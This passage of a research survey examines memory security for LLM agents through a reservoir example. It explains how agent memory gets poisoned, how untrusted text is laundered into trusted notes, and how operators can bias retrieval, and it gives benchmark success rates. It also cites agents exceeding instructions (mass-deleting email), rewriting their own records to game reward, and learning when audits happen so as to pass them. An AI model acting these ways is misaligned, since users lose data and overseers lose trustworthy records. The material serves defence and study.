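Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, make complete parentage a formal requirement. Their Verifiable Memory Governance framework sets five conditions for a store, on writing, provenance, retrieval, rollback and forgetting. The provenance condition, Provenance Visibility, is

PV(M_t) := ∀ m ∈ M_t, Queryable(m) ∧ LineageComplete(m)

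The store M_t meets the condition at time t if every entry m in it meets two requirements. An authorised auditor must be able to look up the provenance record for the current version of m. That record must also identify the events that originally brought the information into the store, and every version of every parent entry that m depends on. Because the condition covers every entry, a single missing arrow from r4 to s makes the whole store fail.

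The auditor cannot confirm that the records are complete by reading them, because nothing in them shows that a parent is missing. Lin and colleagues propose checking completeness against controlled runs, in which the evaluator knows what went into each summary and states in advance which kinds of dependency count. A pass shows that the recording software works under test conditions, but the town has to assume that it works as well on an ordinary night. Tests of this kind are scarce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour and found no benchmark that covers the complete chain.

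The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that provenance gets a fair amount of attention. Of its 435 works, 153 touch on provenance and 72 on authority, meaning what permits an entry to influence an action. These counts are approximate, since a second coder's labels for such properties agreed with the first coder's at a rate of 0.74. But recording where entries came from helps little if the next summary drops that information, and Ding and colleagues find that the dominant ways of condensing a store discard it.

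### How an untrusted claim gains authority

Losing track of an entry's origin is dangerous because an agent may treat its own notes as more reliable than a stranger's website, even when the notes came from that website. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses "laundering" for any step that erases the record of an entry's untrusted origin but keeps the entry's effect on behaviour, and describes three ways to do it.

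The first is the agent's own summary, s. The agent writes the forged two hours into s in its own words and under its own name. Ouyang and Hou stress that a signature doesn't protect against this, because the agent really did write the summary.

A trusted tool can have the same effect by repeating what it receives. If the agent enters the contractor's figure into the town's maintenance planner, the planner may return "recommended closure: 2 hours", which looks like the planner's own advice. Third, the forger can fake agreement by posting the figure on three websites, which the agent then counts as three separate sources.

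Laundering can also happen without an attacker. In February 2026 an email agent deleted over two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports that the system had dropped the instruction to confirm before acting when it condensed the agent's context. Lin and colleagues describe a milder case from a test called PASB, in which an agent's stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

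Agents that lose source labels misattribute facts, a failure known as provenance-role collapse. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) addresses this by giving the model fact records tied to their sources instead of raw search results. But labels help only if the model can interpret them. *LaunderBench* (2026) gave models chains of reports and asked them to separate direct observation, first-hand testimony and hearsay. Some of the twelve models in its main panel made no mistakes, while others mistook relayed reports for first-hand testimony. This is a reason to let ordinary software, rather than the model, decide what an entry may authorise.

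### Binding authority to origin

In Louck's remedy, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels each entry when it enters the store, according to the channel it arrived on and regardless of its content. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own notes may inform it, and outside content has no authority. Anything derived from outside content stays untrusted, however often the agent rewrites it. The monitor gives a tool's output the lowest trust level among the inputs the agent passed to that tool, so it does not need to inspect the tool's inner workings.

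Before a consequential action, the monitor checks the value that matters, here the five-hour closure:

1. If no untrusted entry lies behind the value, the action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, it goes ahead if at least two independent trusted sources back the value.
3. Failing that, it goes ahead only if the user approves this exact action, and the approval works once.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and operators and do not rely on the same data. A laboratory and the intake sensor might qualify, but two displays of the same sensor would not. In the reservoir example, the monitor would trace the five hours through s to r4 and hold the action until two independent sources or an operator confirmed it.

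Louck described the system in TLA+, a language that specifies a system as states and the steps between them, and used the program TLC to explore every state the system could reach. The model is small, with three slots in the store, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. An untrusted entry could not cause an action without the required backing in any of the 3,270 reachable states. When Louck turned off the labelling of entries as they were written, TLC found a violation. It also found one when the decision depended on an entry's content or on a derivation link that rewriting could remove. In that case, an untrusted entry could be written, paraphrased and then acted on.

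Stores with more than three slots need a further argument. Louck wrote a condition that includes the safety rule, then used TLC to confirm that in the small model, every step from a state satisfying the condition leads to another state that satisfies it. The argument that this holds for a store of any size was made by hand.

All of this depends on the labels being correct. Louck assumes that the monitor can authenticate every channel, that the attacker cannot break the cryptography, and that nobody else controls the user's means of approval.

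Louck then tested the system with eight language models. Without a defence, the attacker's action went through in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. Judging entries by their content stopped every direct attack but left the success rate of laundered attacks at 68%. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts at each type of attack succeeded, which puts the true success rate at no more than about 2%, and every legitimate action with proper backing went ahead. When Louck removed the rule that lets confirmed outside information count, attacks still failed, but task completion in a related set of tests fell from 96% to 77%.

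If the labels are right, the zeros follow almost directly from the rule, so they are better evidence that the software implements the rule than that a town could label its channels correctly. The rule's first step accepts a value from a trusted tool without a second source, so a forger who tampers with the sensor could get the agent to act on a false reading at once. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. TMA-NM guards only actions, so an untrusted entry can still influence what the agent tells a resident who asks whether the water is safe.

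### Setting a threshold for influence

A rule that treats everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted becomes burdensome in a store that grows for ten years. The agent would need outside confirmation every time it acted on a summary of a thousand sensor readings and one web page. Ouyang and Hou's system tries to avoid this by estimating how much each parent entry contributed to the derived one.

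Ouyang and Hou number trust from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so that a higher number means more risk. Each arrow from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how strongly p influenced c. The new entry's trust level is then

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[ w(p, c) > τ ] × trust(p)

where the bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 if it does not. The entry takes the riskiest level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough.

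If the threshold is 0.3, sensor readings have level 0 and the forged reading, r4, has level 3, the summary's level depends on r4's weight. At a weight of 0.5, the summary gets level 3, and a gate refuses any sensitive action that depends on it. At 0.2, r4 drops out of the calculation and the summary gets level 0, like a sensor reading. Ouyang and Hou tested both weights at this threshold, and the attack failed at 0.5 and succeeded at 0.2.

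They prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of any chain of summaries as long as every weight in the chain exceeds a threshold, τ. But weights may shrink as one summary feeds the next. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 70% of the one before, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less safe, and a threshold that works for one summary may fail for a summary of summaries. These figures come from a scripted schedule, and it is unknown how quickly a real model's estimated weights would shrink.

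The main results also come from scripted tests, with one scenario for each of three kinds of attack. Signatures alone stopped one attack, and the full system stopped all three. In a small trial with a live model, the agent took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without the defence and in none with it. Because there were so few runs, the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%.

The system can also check each value in an action separately and replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source. In 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in view preserved none of the legitimate actions. Checking each value separately preserved nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. For the reservoir, the system could replace the five hours with a figure from a trusted procedure and let the agent continue.

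Louck tested a lineage check modelled on this system, and 47% of laundered attacks got past it. This is compatible with Ouyang and Hou's results. In Louck's version, a summary can lose its link to the untrusted source, and the check then treats it as trusted. In Ouyang and Hou's main tests, the software gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, so the link is always there. They confirm that an attack succeeds if the agent writes a summary without declaring its untrusted parent and the software did not detect the agent retrieving that parent. Their stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a genuine instruction that the user saved directly. For a town that values safety over convenience, the sensible choice is to count everything in the model's context as a parent, which makes the two remedies similar.

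### Influence that no arrow captures

A language model's output doesn't show which entries shaped a sentence, so the weight given to each entry is an estimate. Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to make that estimate. The first counts every retrieved entry, including those that had no effect. The second uses another model to score each parent entry's influence, but text inside an entry may manipulate that model, and their precautions reduce this risk without removing it. The third uses the original model's attention, an internal measure of how much it draws on each part of its input. This requires access to the model's parameters, and Ouyang and Hou have not yet measured how well it works. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) uses a method similar to the second, in which a model lists the entries behind a stored conclusion and gives its confidence in each.

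Some influences cannot be traced to an entry. Lin and colleagues cite MemForm, which found that the order in which a system consolidates valid experiences can change its later behaviour, and R²ECAP, which found that reusing a model's saved internal state can lead to a different decision from rereading the same text. The model's frozen weights can also influence a summary. If the model learned in training that river intakes usually clear within five hours, that may affect the summary more than any of the four readings. PROV can name the model as the agent responsible. However, *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) explains that PROV describes what a pipeline did, not how any one stage computed its result.

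This objection weakens explanation more than prevention. If outside software records everything the model was shown, the list of parents may be too long, but it will include every entry in that text. That is enough for a gate that blocks anything with an untrusted ancestor, but it doesn't show that r4 caused the early reopening. To test that, the auditor could remove r4 from the text, run the same frozen model on it several times, since its wording may vary, and see whether the figure changes to six. The town would need to have kept the full text, because a hash can confirm a copy but can't be used to recreate one.

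Even proof that an entry influenced an action would not show that the entry justified it. Wang and colleagues note that a false entry can cause an action while supporting nothing. If information flowed from an entry to a claim but nobody has established that the entry supports the claim, they record only a "candidate" link, which an auditor still has to assess.

Correct provenance also doesn't make a claim true. If the forger had tampered with the sensor, r4 would have had a trusted label, a valid signature and a complete record. Conversely, a resident who phones to report brown water is an untrusted source but may be right. Lin and colleagues cite experiments with plain false statements in which ranking untrusted sources lower could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. To find out how long the water stayed cloudy, the auditor needs an independent measurement taken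 at the time of the storm, such as a laboratory sample.

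## Who curates the store and how entries are admitted

Provenance can show that the agent copied r4 from a contractor's website, but not who allowed this or under what rule. Those questions concern curation, which covers six powers that different people or programs can hold. One party proposes an entry, as the intake sensor does with each reading, and another approves or rejects it. Others may summarise old entries into new ones, rank entries so that some reach the agent first, and delete those that should no longer count. Somebody also sets the rules, such as which websites the agent may copy from.

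One of these powers can be enough to steer the agent. In the solvent example, an engineer who could only tune the search would raise the chance of closing the intake from 0.23 to 0.86 without changing any entries. Someone who summarises thirty storm records can leave out the five that don't fit. Setting the rules is the broadest power because whoever holds it can assign the other five powers.

### Who could hold these powers

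| Holder | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Can read every entry and keep pace with its own writing | Judges its own mistakes, and may have read the attacker's text |
| Its user | Knows what is private and what they actually asked for | Has little time and sees only their own dealings with the agent |
| The operator | Has the staff, the equipment and usually the legal responsibility | Benefits from a record that makes it look good |
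| An outside board | Has less to gain from a particular entry, and can hear disputes | Works slowly and relies on the operator for information |
| An open community | Brings local knowledge and many reviewers | Is exposed to organised groups, and may take repetition for agreement |

None of the five suits all six powers. Proposing and summarising must be quick, which favours the agent, while the rules change rarely and should be set independently. For the reservoir, a sensible division would let the sensors and the agent propose entries and let ordinary software admit routine readings. An engineer would approve any entry that changes a limit or a procedure. An outside board would set the rules, and deletions would need its agreement. Any of these parties, even the board, could abuse its position, but splitting the powers means it would need another party's help.

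### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes a simpler division between users and agents. It concerns episodic memories, an agent's records of events it took part in, and rests on four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the records, directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete records.
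3. Users should be able to isolate the records and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their records.

A store made of text files largely meets the first and third principles already. The second matters partly for privacy, since a household robot's records could let one family member spy on another, and partly for safety. DeChant imagines a robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When it is later asked to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. The owner could delete that record or add an example of what not to do.

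DeChant also points out that an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but not its own history. Records of that history are therefore unusually easy to withhold from the agent. This could matter for safety audits, because an agent that remembers past audits might learn when they happen and how to pass them.

The fourth principle guards against agents cheating by changing their own records. If an agent's reward depends on a report it compiles from those records, changing them may be easier than doing the work. For example, a reservoir agent scored on hours of clear water could raise its score by rewriting the readings that show cloudy water.

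DeChant acknowledges some tension between giving users complete control and keeping records intact. The principles also conflict with how most current agents learn. Read strictly, the fourth principle forbids an agent to add, delete or change anything after a record is created, which would rule out the skill rewriting in *Memento-Skills*. A town could keep the raw records beyond the agent's reach and let the agent write summaries in a separate layer. That would preserve the evidence, but the agent would mostly act on the summaries, so somebody would still have to supervise them.

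In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured how long such supervision takes. Experienced reviewers checked ten stores of 50 entries each, using software that highlighted doubtful phrases and let them accept or edit an entry with one click. A store took about 7 minutes, or 8.4 seconds per entry, compared with an hour, or 72 seconds per entry, using a spreadsheet. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a deployed assistant may still produce thousands of entries a day. At 3,000 a day, review would take 7 hours daily with their software and 60 hours without it. The entries in the study were tips for using Microsoft Office, and checking a turbidity reading against a laboratory sample would take longer.

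One remedy they suggest is reviewing a sample of entries. If 30 of the day's 3,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker has planted a single entry, the chance of including it is only 10%. Sampling can therefore reveal a fault that produces many wrong entries, such as a failing sensor, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who plants very few.

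### What happens when agents reuse their own records

If people can't read everything, an alternative is to let the agent decide what to keep. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, run mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000) and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices (1,200). Each started with 100 or 180 worked examples and consulted one to four similar ones per task. After each task, one of four rules determined whether the agent's attempt was added to the store.

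| Rule for adding attempts | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Add what the correct answer confirms | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The percentages are shares of tasks completed successfully. Storing everything made the health and driving agents worse than not learning at all. In the network test it made no real difference, changing the result by a quarter of a percentage point, or three tasks. Using a language model to decide which entries to admit nearly doubled the health agent's score, but the driving agent did worse than it had with its starting store. Xiong and colleagues call the strictest rule human evaluation, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each attempt with the known answer. The bottom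 row therefore shows what a reviewer with an answer key could achieve.

The agents did worse because they tended to copy the stored output, right or wrong, when a new task closely resembled a stored one. A wrong output could then enter the store and become an example for the next task. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tests with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past outputs with correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start, and its lead grew under the two looser rules, but the ordinary agent gradually caught up under the strict rule. In another test, they added errors to the driving agent's starting store and prevented the agent from adding new entries. Performance still fell sharply within 500 tasks, so bad starting entries can do lasting damage on their own.

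Deleting entries that had led to poor results helped only when those results were judged reliably. When they were checked against the correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's score from 63.33% to 67.67%. When a language model judged them, deletion lowered the score from 60.67% to 53.08%, because the model sometimes removed useful examples. The reservoir agent is closer to the second case because it has no answer key and would choose what to keep and discard with the same faulty judgement.

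Later studies that Lin and colleagues survey found related loops. Shang and colleagues (2026) had an agent distil new skills from its use of old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all. Kaneko and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which agents repeated what they had stored about a user's personal attributes, and the user's replies then reinforced the stored profile. If a town relies on users to correct the store, the agent's earlier entries are therefore likely to influence some of those corrections.

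### Votes and shared stores

Several agents might catch mistakes that one would miss. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in fictional scenarios with teams of six agents that shared a store for six rounds. A separate model then answered a question using only the store. If the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this model repeated the claim in 97–99% of tests.

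Li and colleagues compared rules for admitting claims, using four language models with 100 scenarios each. The table shows the shares of false and true claims that four of the rules admitted for Qwen3.5-9B, the study's main model, and Claude Opus 5, the strongest.

| Admission rule | Qwen3.5-9B: false | Qwen3.5-9B: true | Claude Opus 5: false | Claude Opus 5: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of cited sources | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% |
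| Language-model judge | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
| Two independent sources | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% |
| Source labelled authoritative | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% |

Claude Opus 5 rejected more claims than Qwen but was no better at telling true claims from false ones, since it rejected both at about the same rate. Requiring two independent sources worked worse, admitting a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. The software merged near-identical copies before counting sources, but a reworded copy could still count as a second source, and many true claims had only one source.

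The rule based on source labels worked best, although it depends entirely on the labels. The final model answered 90% of cases correctly in the two kinds of scenario where an authoritative source confirmed the truth, but none in the mixed scenarios, where the agents had to combine a background fact with later information. No rule reliably stopped false claims in all three forms (exact copies, paraphrases, and paraphrases labelled authoritative) unless it used inside information about who had copied whom.

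These were teams of models, and a community of residents would bring information that six copies of one model lack. But residents also read the same websites as one another, and if ten of them had copied the contractor's figure, a vote count would not show it.

### How hostile entries get in

So far the errors have been accidental. Poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry into the store on purpose, so that it steers what the agent does later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who cannot reach the store, the agent's instructions or the user's messages. They can only plant text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. That text can reach the store through four channels:

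- Direct instruction: the agent reads text telling it to save something, and complies.
- Standing policy: the agent's own instructions tell it to save anything important, and it decides that the planted text qualifies.
- Compaction: the software condenses a long session into a summary for the store, and the planted text survives.
- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, including a step the attacker introduced.

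Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine weaknesses.

| Weakness | Part of the system | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Model | Direct instruction |
| It loses track of which source a statement came from | Model | Standing policy, compaction |
| The policy on what to save is vague | Prompt | Standing policy |
| The summarising instructions don't separate trusted from untrusted text | Prompt | Compaction |
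| Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write and storage | Software | All except experience to procedure |
| Text from every source shares one context | Software | All except experience to procedure |
| An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying long text | Software | Compaction |
| Nothing checks a new skill | Software | Experience to procedure |
| Each error-free run counts as proof that a skill is sound | Software | Experience to procedure |

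The last weakness is especially troublesome for an agent meant to run for decades. A poisoned skill that runs without an error message looks successful, so the agent keeps it and builds later improvements around the malicious step.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same language model (GPT-OSS-120B) in both. The planted content reached the store in 34% of OpenClaw cases and 67% of HERMES cases, averaged over the kinds of attack. They then opened a new session with a related request. The response reflected the planted entry for 17% of the entries OpenClaw had written and 65% of those HERMES had written. This second pair of rates excludes failed writes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives the chance that an attack works from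 start to finish, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

With the same model, false facts written to look like ordinary policy got into HERMES's store in 64.5% of cases and into OpenClaw's in 8.3%. The difference comes from the surrounding software. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its notes after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its whole store at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw loads an entry only when the model searches for one. The features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to poison, and a town can reduce the risk by choosing a more cautious program without changing the model.

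### Writing, retrieval and use as separate rates

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a document could make an assistant save a made-up fact about its user, and whether that fact would then influence a later conversation. They measured each stage separately. Some planted facts concerned conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences, and others concerned actions, such as how to handle files. In the table, which covers assistants that write to their own store, the later stages use requests related to the planted fact.

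| Stage | What the rate is a share of | GPT-5.5 | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, conversation | 500 attempts | 99.8% | 64.2–99.8% |
| Writing, actions | 200 attempts | 91.5% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Retrieval, conversation | 100 sessions with the entry already in the store | 92% | 90–95% |
| Retrieval, actions | 100 sessions with the entry already in the store | 96% | 94–98% |
| Use, conversation | 100 sessions with the entry already in view | 54% | 42–85% |
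| Use, actions | 100 sessions with the entry already in view | 79% | 60–89% |

GPT-5.5 wrote 99.8% of planted conversational facts to its store, but this figure doesn't measure how often the attack changed the model's later behaviour. The 60–89% for actions applies only once the entry is in the model's context, although the paper's introduction once describes it as a retrieval rate. Across all three stages, attacks succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversational tests and 3.0–66.0% of action tests, depending on the model. When the later request was unrelated to the planted fact, the overall success rate was at most 5%.

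The writing rates are high partly because an automated search had refined the planted text. A simpler attack from earlier research got GPT-5.5 to write the conversational facts in only 4.2% of attempts. GPT-5.5's rates also fell, to 75.0% for conversation and 46.5% for actions, when a separate program decided what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public website of each of three assistants, and 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these counts confirm that the problem exists in real products but do not measure how common it is.

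Extra instructions telling the model not to save facts from outside documents helped, but not reliably. The best set of instructions cut GPT-5.5's rate for conversational facts to 1.2%. When the attacker adapted to those instructions, the rate rose to 15.2%, and Kimi-K2.6's rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Such instructions rely on the same model that the attacker's text can influence.

### Authorising a write

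A check outside the model avoids that problem. The first of the five conditions in Lin and colleagues' governance framework, Write Authorization, states what such a check must establish:

WA(M_t) := ∀ m ∈ M_t, src(m) ≠ ⊥ ∧ auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here src(m) is the source of entry m, ⊥ means that no source is on record, and t_w(m) is the time m was written. The function auth_W returns 1 if the source is who it claims to be, the source made this write, and the policy in force at that time allowed it. The store M_t meets the condition only if every entry passes. A field marked "approved" is not enough for an entry to pass, because the evaluator has to apply the policy independently.

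The forged report that intake B clears in two hours, r4, fails if the town's policy admits only sensors and engineers. It passes, even though it is forged, if the policy lets the agent save anything from a registered contractor's website. Under a policy that lets anyone write anything, the store would satisfy the formula even if it held every identifiable forger's work. Lin and colleagues accept that the policy has to suit the threat, and that acting on an entry requires further checks on its factual basis and on permission to act.

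The formula applies the policy that was in force when an entry was written. If the town stops trusting contractors' websites in May, entries from April still pass because the April policy allowed them, so the engineers would have to look for them separately. Summaries need similar care, because if the agent was entitled to write s, the formula will accept it even though r4 is one of its parents.

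### Human review before the store freezes

In VerificAgent, Nguyen and colleagues have people approve the store's entries. An agent first practises on 50 Office tasks and writes down lessons. Experts then correct or remove entries with the help of AI suggestions, and the store freezes before the agent starts real work. On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use-preview model succeeded 25% of the time with no store, 47% with its own lessons and 52% after the experts' corrections. Most of the improvement came from the agent's own lessons, and the experts' review added about two successful tasks.

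Review may be more valuable for security. Nguyen and colleagues tried to plant 60 harmful instructions. Automatic filters stopped 47, and reviewers removed the other 13. But 13 is too few to show that reviewers rarely miss one, since a reviewer who misses one in ten would have about a 25% chance of catching them all. The test also counted an instruction as planted only if it survived almost word for word, within two edits, so a reworded version with the same meaning would have counted as blocked. The filters may therefore have stopped fewer than 47.

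Freezing the store also stops the agent from learning. A town could instead queue new entries and review them in batches before adding them to the store. Readings needed during a storm could not wait for the next batch, so they would have to go in automatically. An attacker would then target that automatic route.

### Why screening misses a plain falsehood

Automatic screening can check entries as fast as the agent writes them. Dash and colleagues tried four tools built to detect hidden instructions. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command to save something, but only 43% of those without. Retraining or adapting three of the tools for this purpose improved two modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

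In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the hardest case for screening, an ordinary sentence that is false. For each of 120 questions about past conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store and reduced the share of questions the system answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The screening software, which Karunanidhi's company makes, caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test but rejected none of these false entries.

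Karunanidhi argues that a better text scanner would not solve this. "The water clears in two hours" and "the water clears in six hours" are equally ordinary sentences, and only something outside the text can show which is true. This argument applies to any check limited to the text, but many of the reservoir's entries could be checked against the sensor.

When screening fails, the ranking of entries has to carry the defence. Karunanidhi's system gives each entry a score:

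score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question, and trust is 0 for outside sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. With the product's default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, that threshold is 0.175. The false entries used the question's wording, which made their similarity 0.32 higher, so the defence made no measurable difference and accuracy was 32%.

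Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 48%. It also excluded almost all evidence from outside sources. When Karunanidhi removed the false entries and marked the genuine evidence as untrusted, as might happen with a true report from a website, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because none of that evidence reached the model. For the reservoir, a weight strong enough to keep out the forged report could also keep out every resident's report of brown water. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those entries' scores, but has not built or tested this.

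Another option is to admit an entry provisionally and check it when an action depends on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats this as a choice between acting, paying for a check and declining to act. Only actions that change something reach this stage. Suppose an entry has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check costs 5 and catches nine errors in ten without false alarms, and declining to act costs 50. If acting on a wrong entry would cost L, the expected costs are:

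act: 0.02 L

check first: 5 + 0.018 × 50 + 0.002 L

decline: 50

Acting at once has the lowest expected loss while L is below about 330. Above that, the agent should check the entry first, and beyond about 22,000 it should decline to act, because even the small chance that the check misses an error is too great a risk. The same entry could be good enough for a maintenance reminder but not for opening an intake. Checking entries only when the stakes require it saves a great deal of review, since most entries never drive a serious action. But this approach relies on a reasonable estimate of how likely the entry is to be wrong, and a well-placed forgery will look more reliable than it is.

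### Legal rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have faced a version of this problem with products that keep changing after approval. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This definition covers the whole system, so a store that changes what the agent does looks like adaptiveness on any ordinary reading, though a town might argue that its agent stopped learning when the weights froze.

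The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in water supply. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If they keep logs only for that minimum, a summary in a store that grows for ten years could outlast the logs of the readings behind it by nine and a half years.

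When a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs through a feedback loop. The copied errors that Xiong and colleagues measured spread through the same kind of loop, although an error is not necessarily a bias in the Act's sense. The Act also calls for providers to monitor their systems after sale. Its preamble, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives continued learning as one reason for this and calls for providers to report serious incidents, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

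These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law, dated 8 July 2026 in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, which include water supply, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as machinery. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It also reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has been published, so a town planning its logs has little official detail to follow.

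Under the Act, changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification, and so need no fresh assessment, if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this rule for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Under its December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

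The reservoir agent's town could write a similar plan, even though the agent isn't a medical device. New sensor readings might enter freely, a new dosing procedure might have to pass a fixed set of tests before entry, and a change to the list of trusted sources might need the board's approval. Such a plan works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. A contaminant that chemists identify in twenty years would probably fall outside it, so the town would have to go back to the regulator before the agent could act on the discovery.

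## Checking which entries the agent was shown

Admission rules determine what enters the store, but an agent reads only a few entries each time it acts. Whoever runs the search can therefore steer the agent without adding, changing or deleting any entries, as in the solvent example. Lin and colleagues treat retrieval as a chokepoint rather than a neutral lookup because it controls which entries the model reasons from. To detect this steering, the auditor needs evidence about the search itself.

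### How a search picks entries

Many agents search their knowledge stores by meaning. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the agent's language model, turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. Entries with similar meanings should have points that are close together. The search software also turns the query into a point and returns the k entries whose points are nearest to it.

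Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the reservoir agent sends a query about whether intake B can reopen after a storm, and the query's vector is (3, 4).

| Entry | Point | Squared distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| "Close intake B for six hours after heavy rain" | (3, 5) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| "Intake B still cloudy at 09:00" | (5, 4) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
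| "Intake B is usually clear by morning" | (1, 3) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Map of the sensors | (9, 1) | 36 + 9 = 45 |

If k is 2, the agent sees the six-hour rule and the reading that the water is still cloudy.

Calculating every distance takes too long in a store of many millions of entries, so large systems use approximate search. Some group the entries into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the query. Others link each entry to its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. Either method can miss the nearest entry even when it works as designed, so one missing entry is poor evidence of cheating. The auditor can instead check whether the operator ran the agreed search on the agreed data.

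### How an operator can bend the results

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an operator can depart from the agreed search. The operator might answer from a stale snapshot, taken before the solvent limit fell to 10, or from a mixture of old and new data. The operator might also cut the search short by opening two clusters instead of eight, which saves money and looks like an ordinary miss.

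The operator can also bias the ranking. If the software multiplies the distance of every cloudy-water reading by 1.5, the distance of the 09:00 reading rises from 4 to 6. The note that the intake is usually clear by morning has a distance of 5, so it takes second place, and the agent never sees that the water is still cloudy. All the entries it receives are genuine, and nothing in the list looks wrong.

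### Commit, answer, prove

V3DB is a search system that lets an operator prove, when challenged, that a result came from the agreed search. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a short certificate that a computation was done correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private data, so V3DB suits operators who cannot publish their store.

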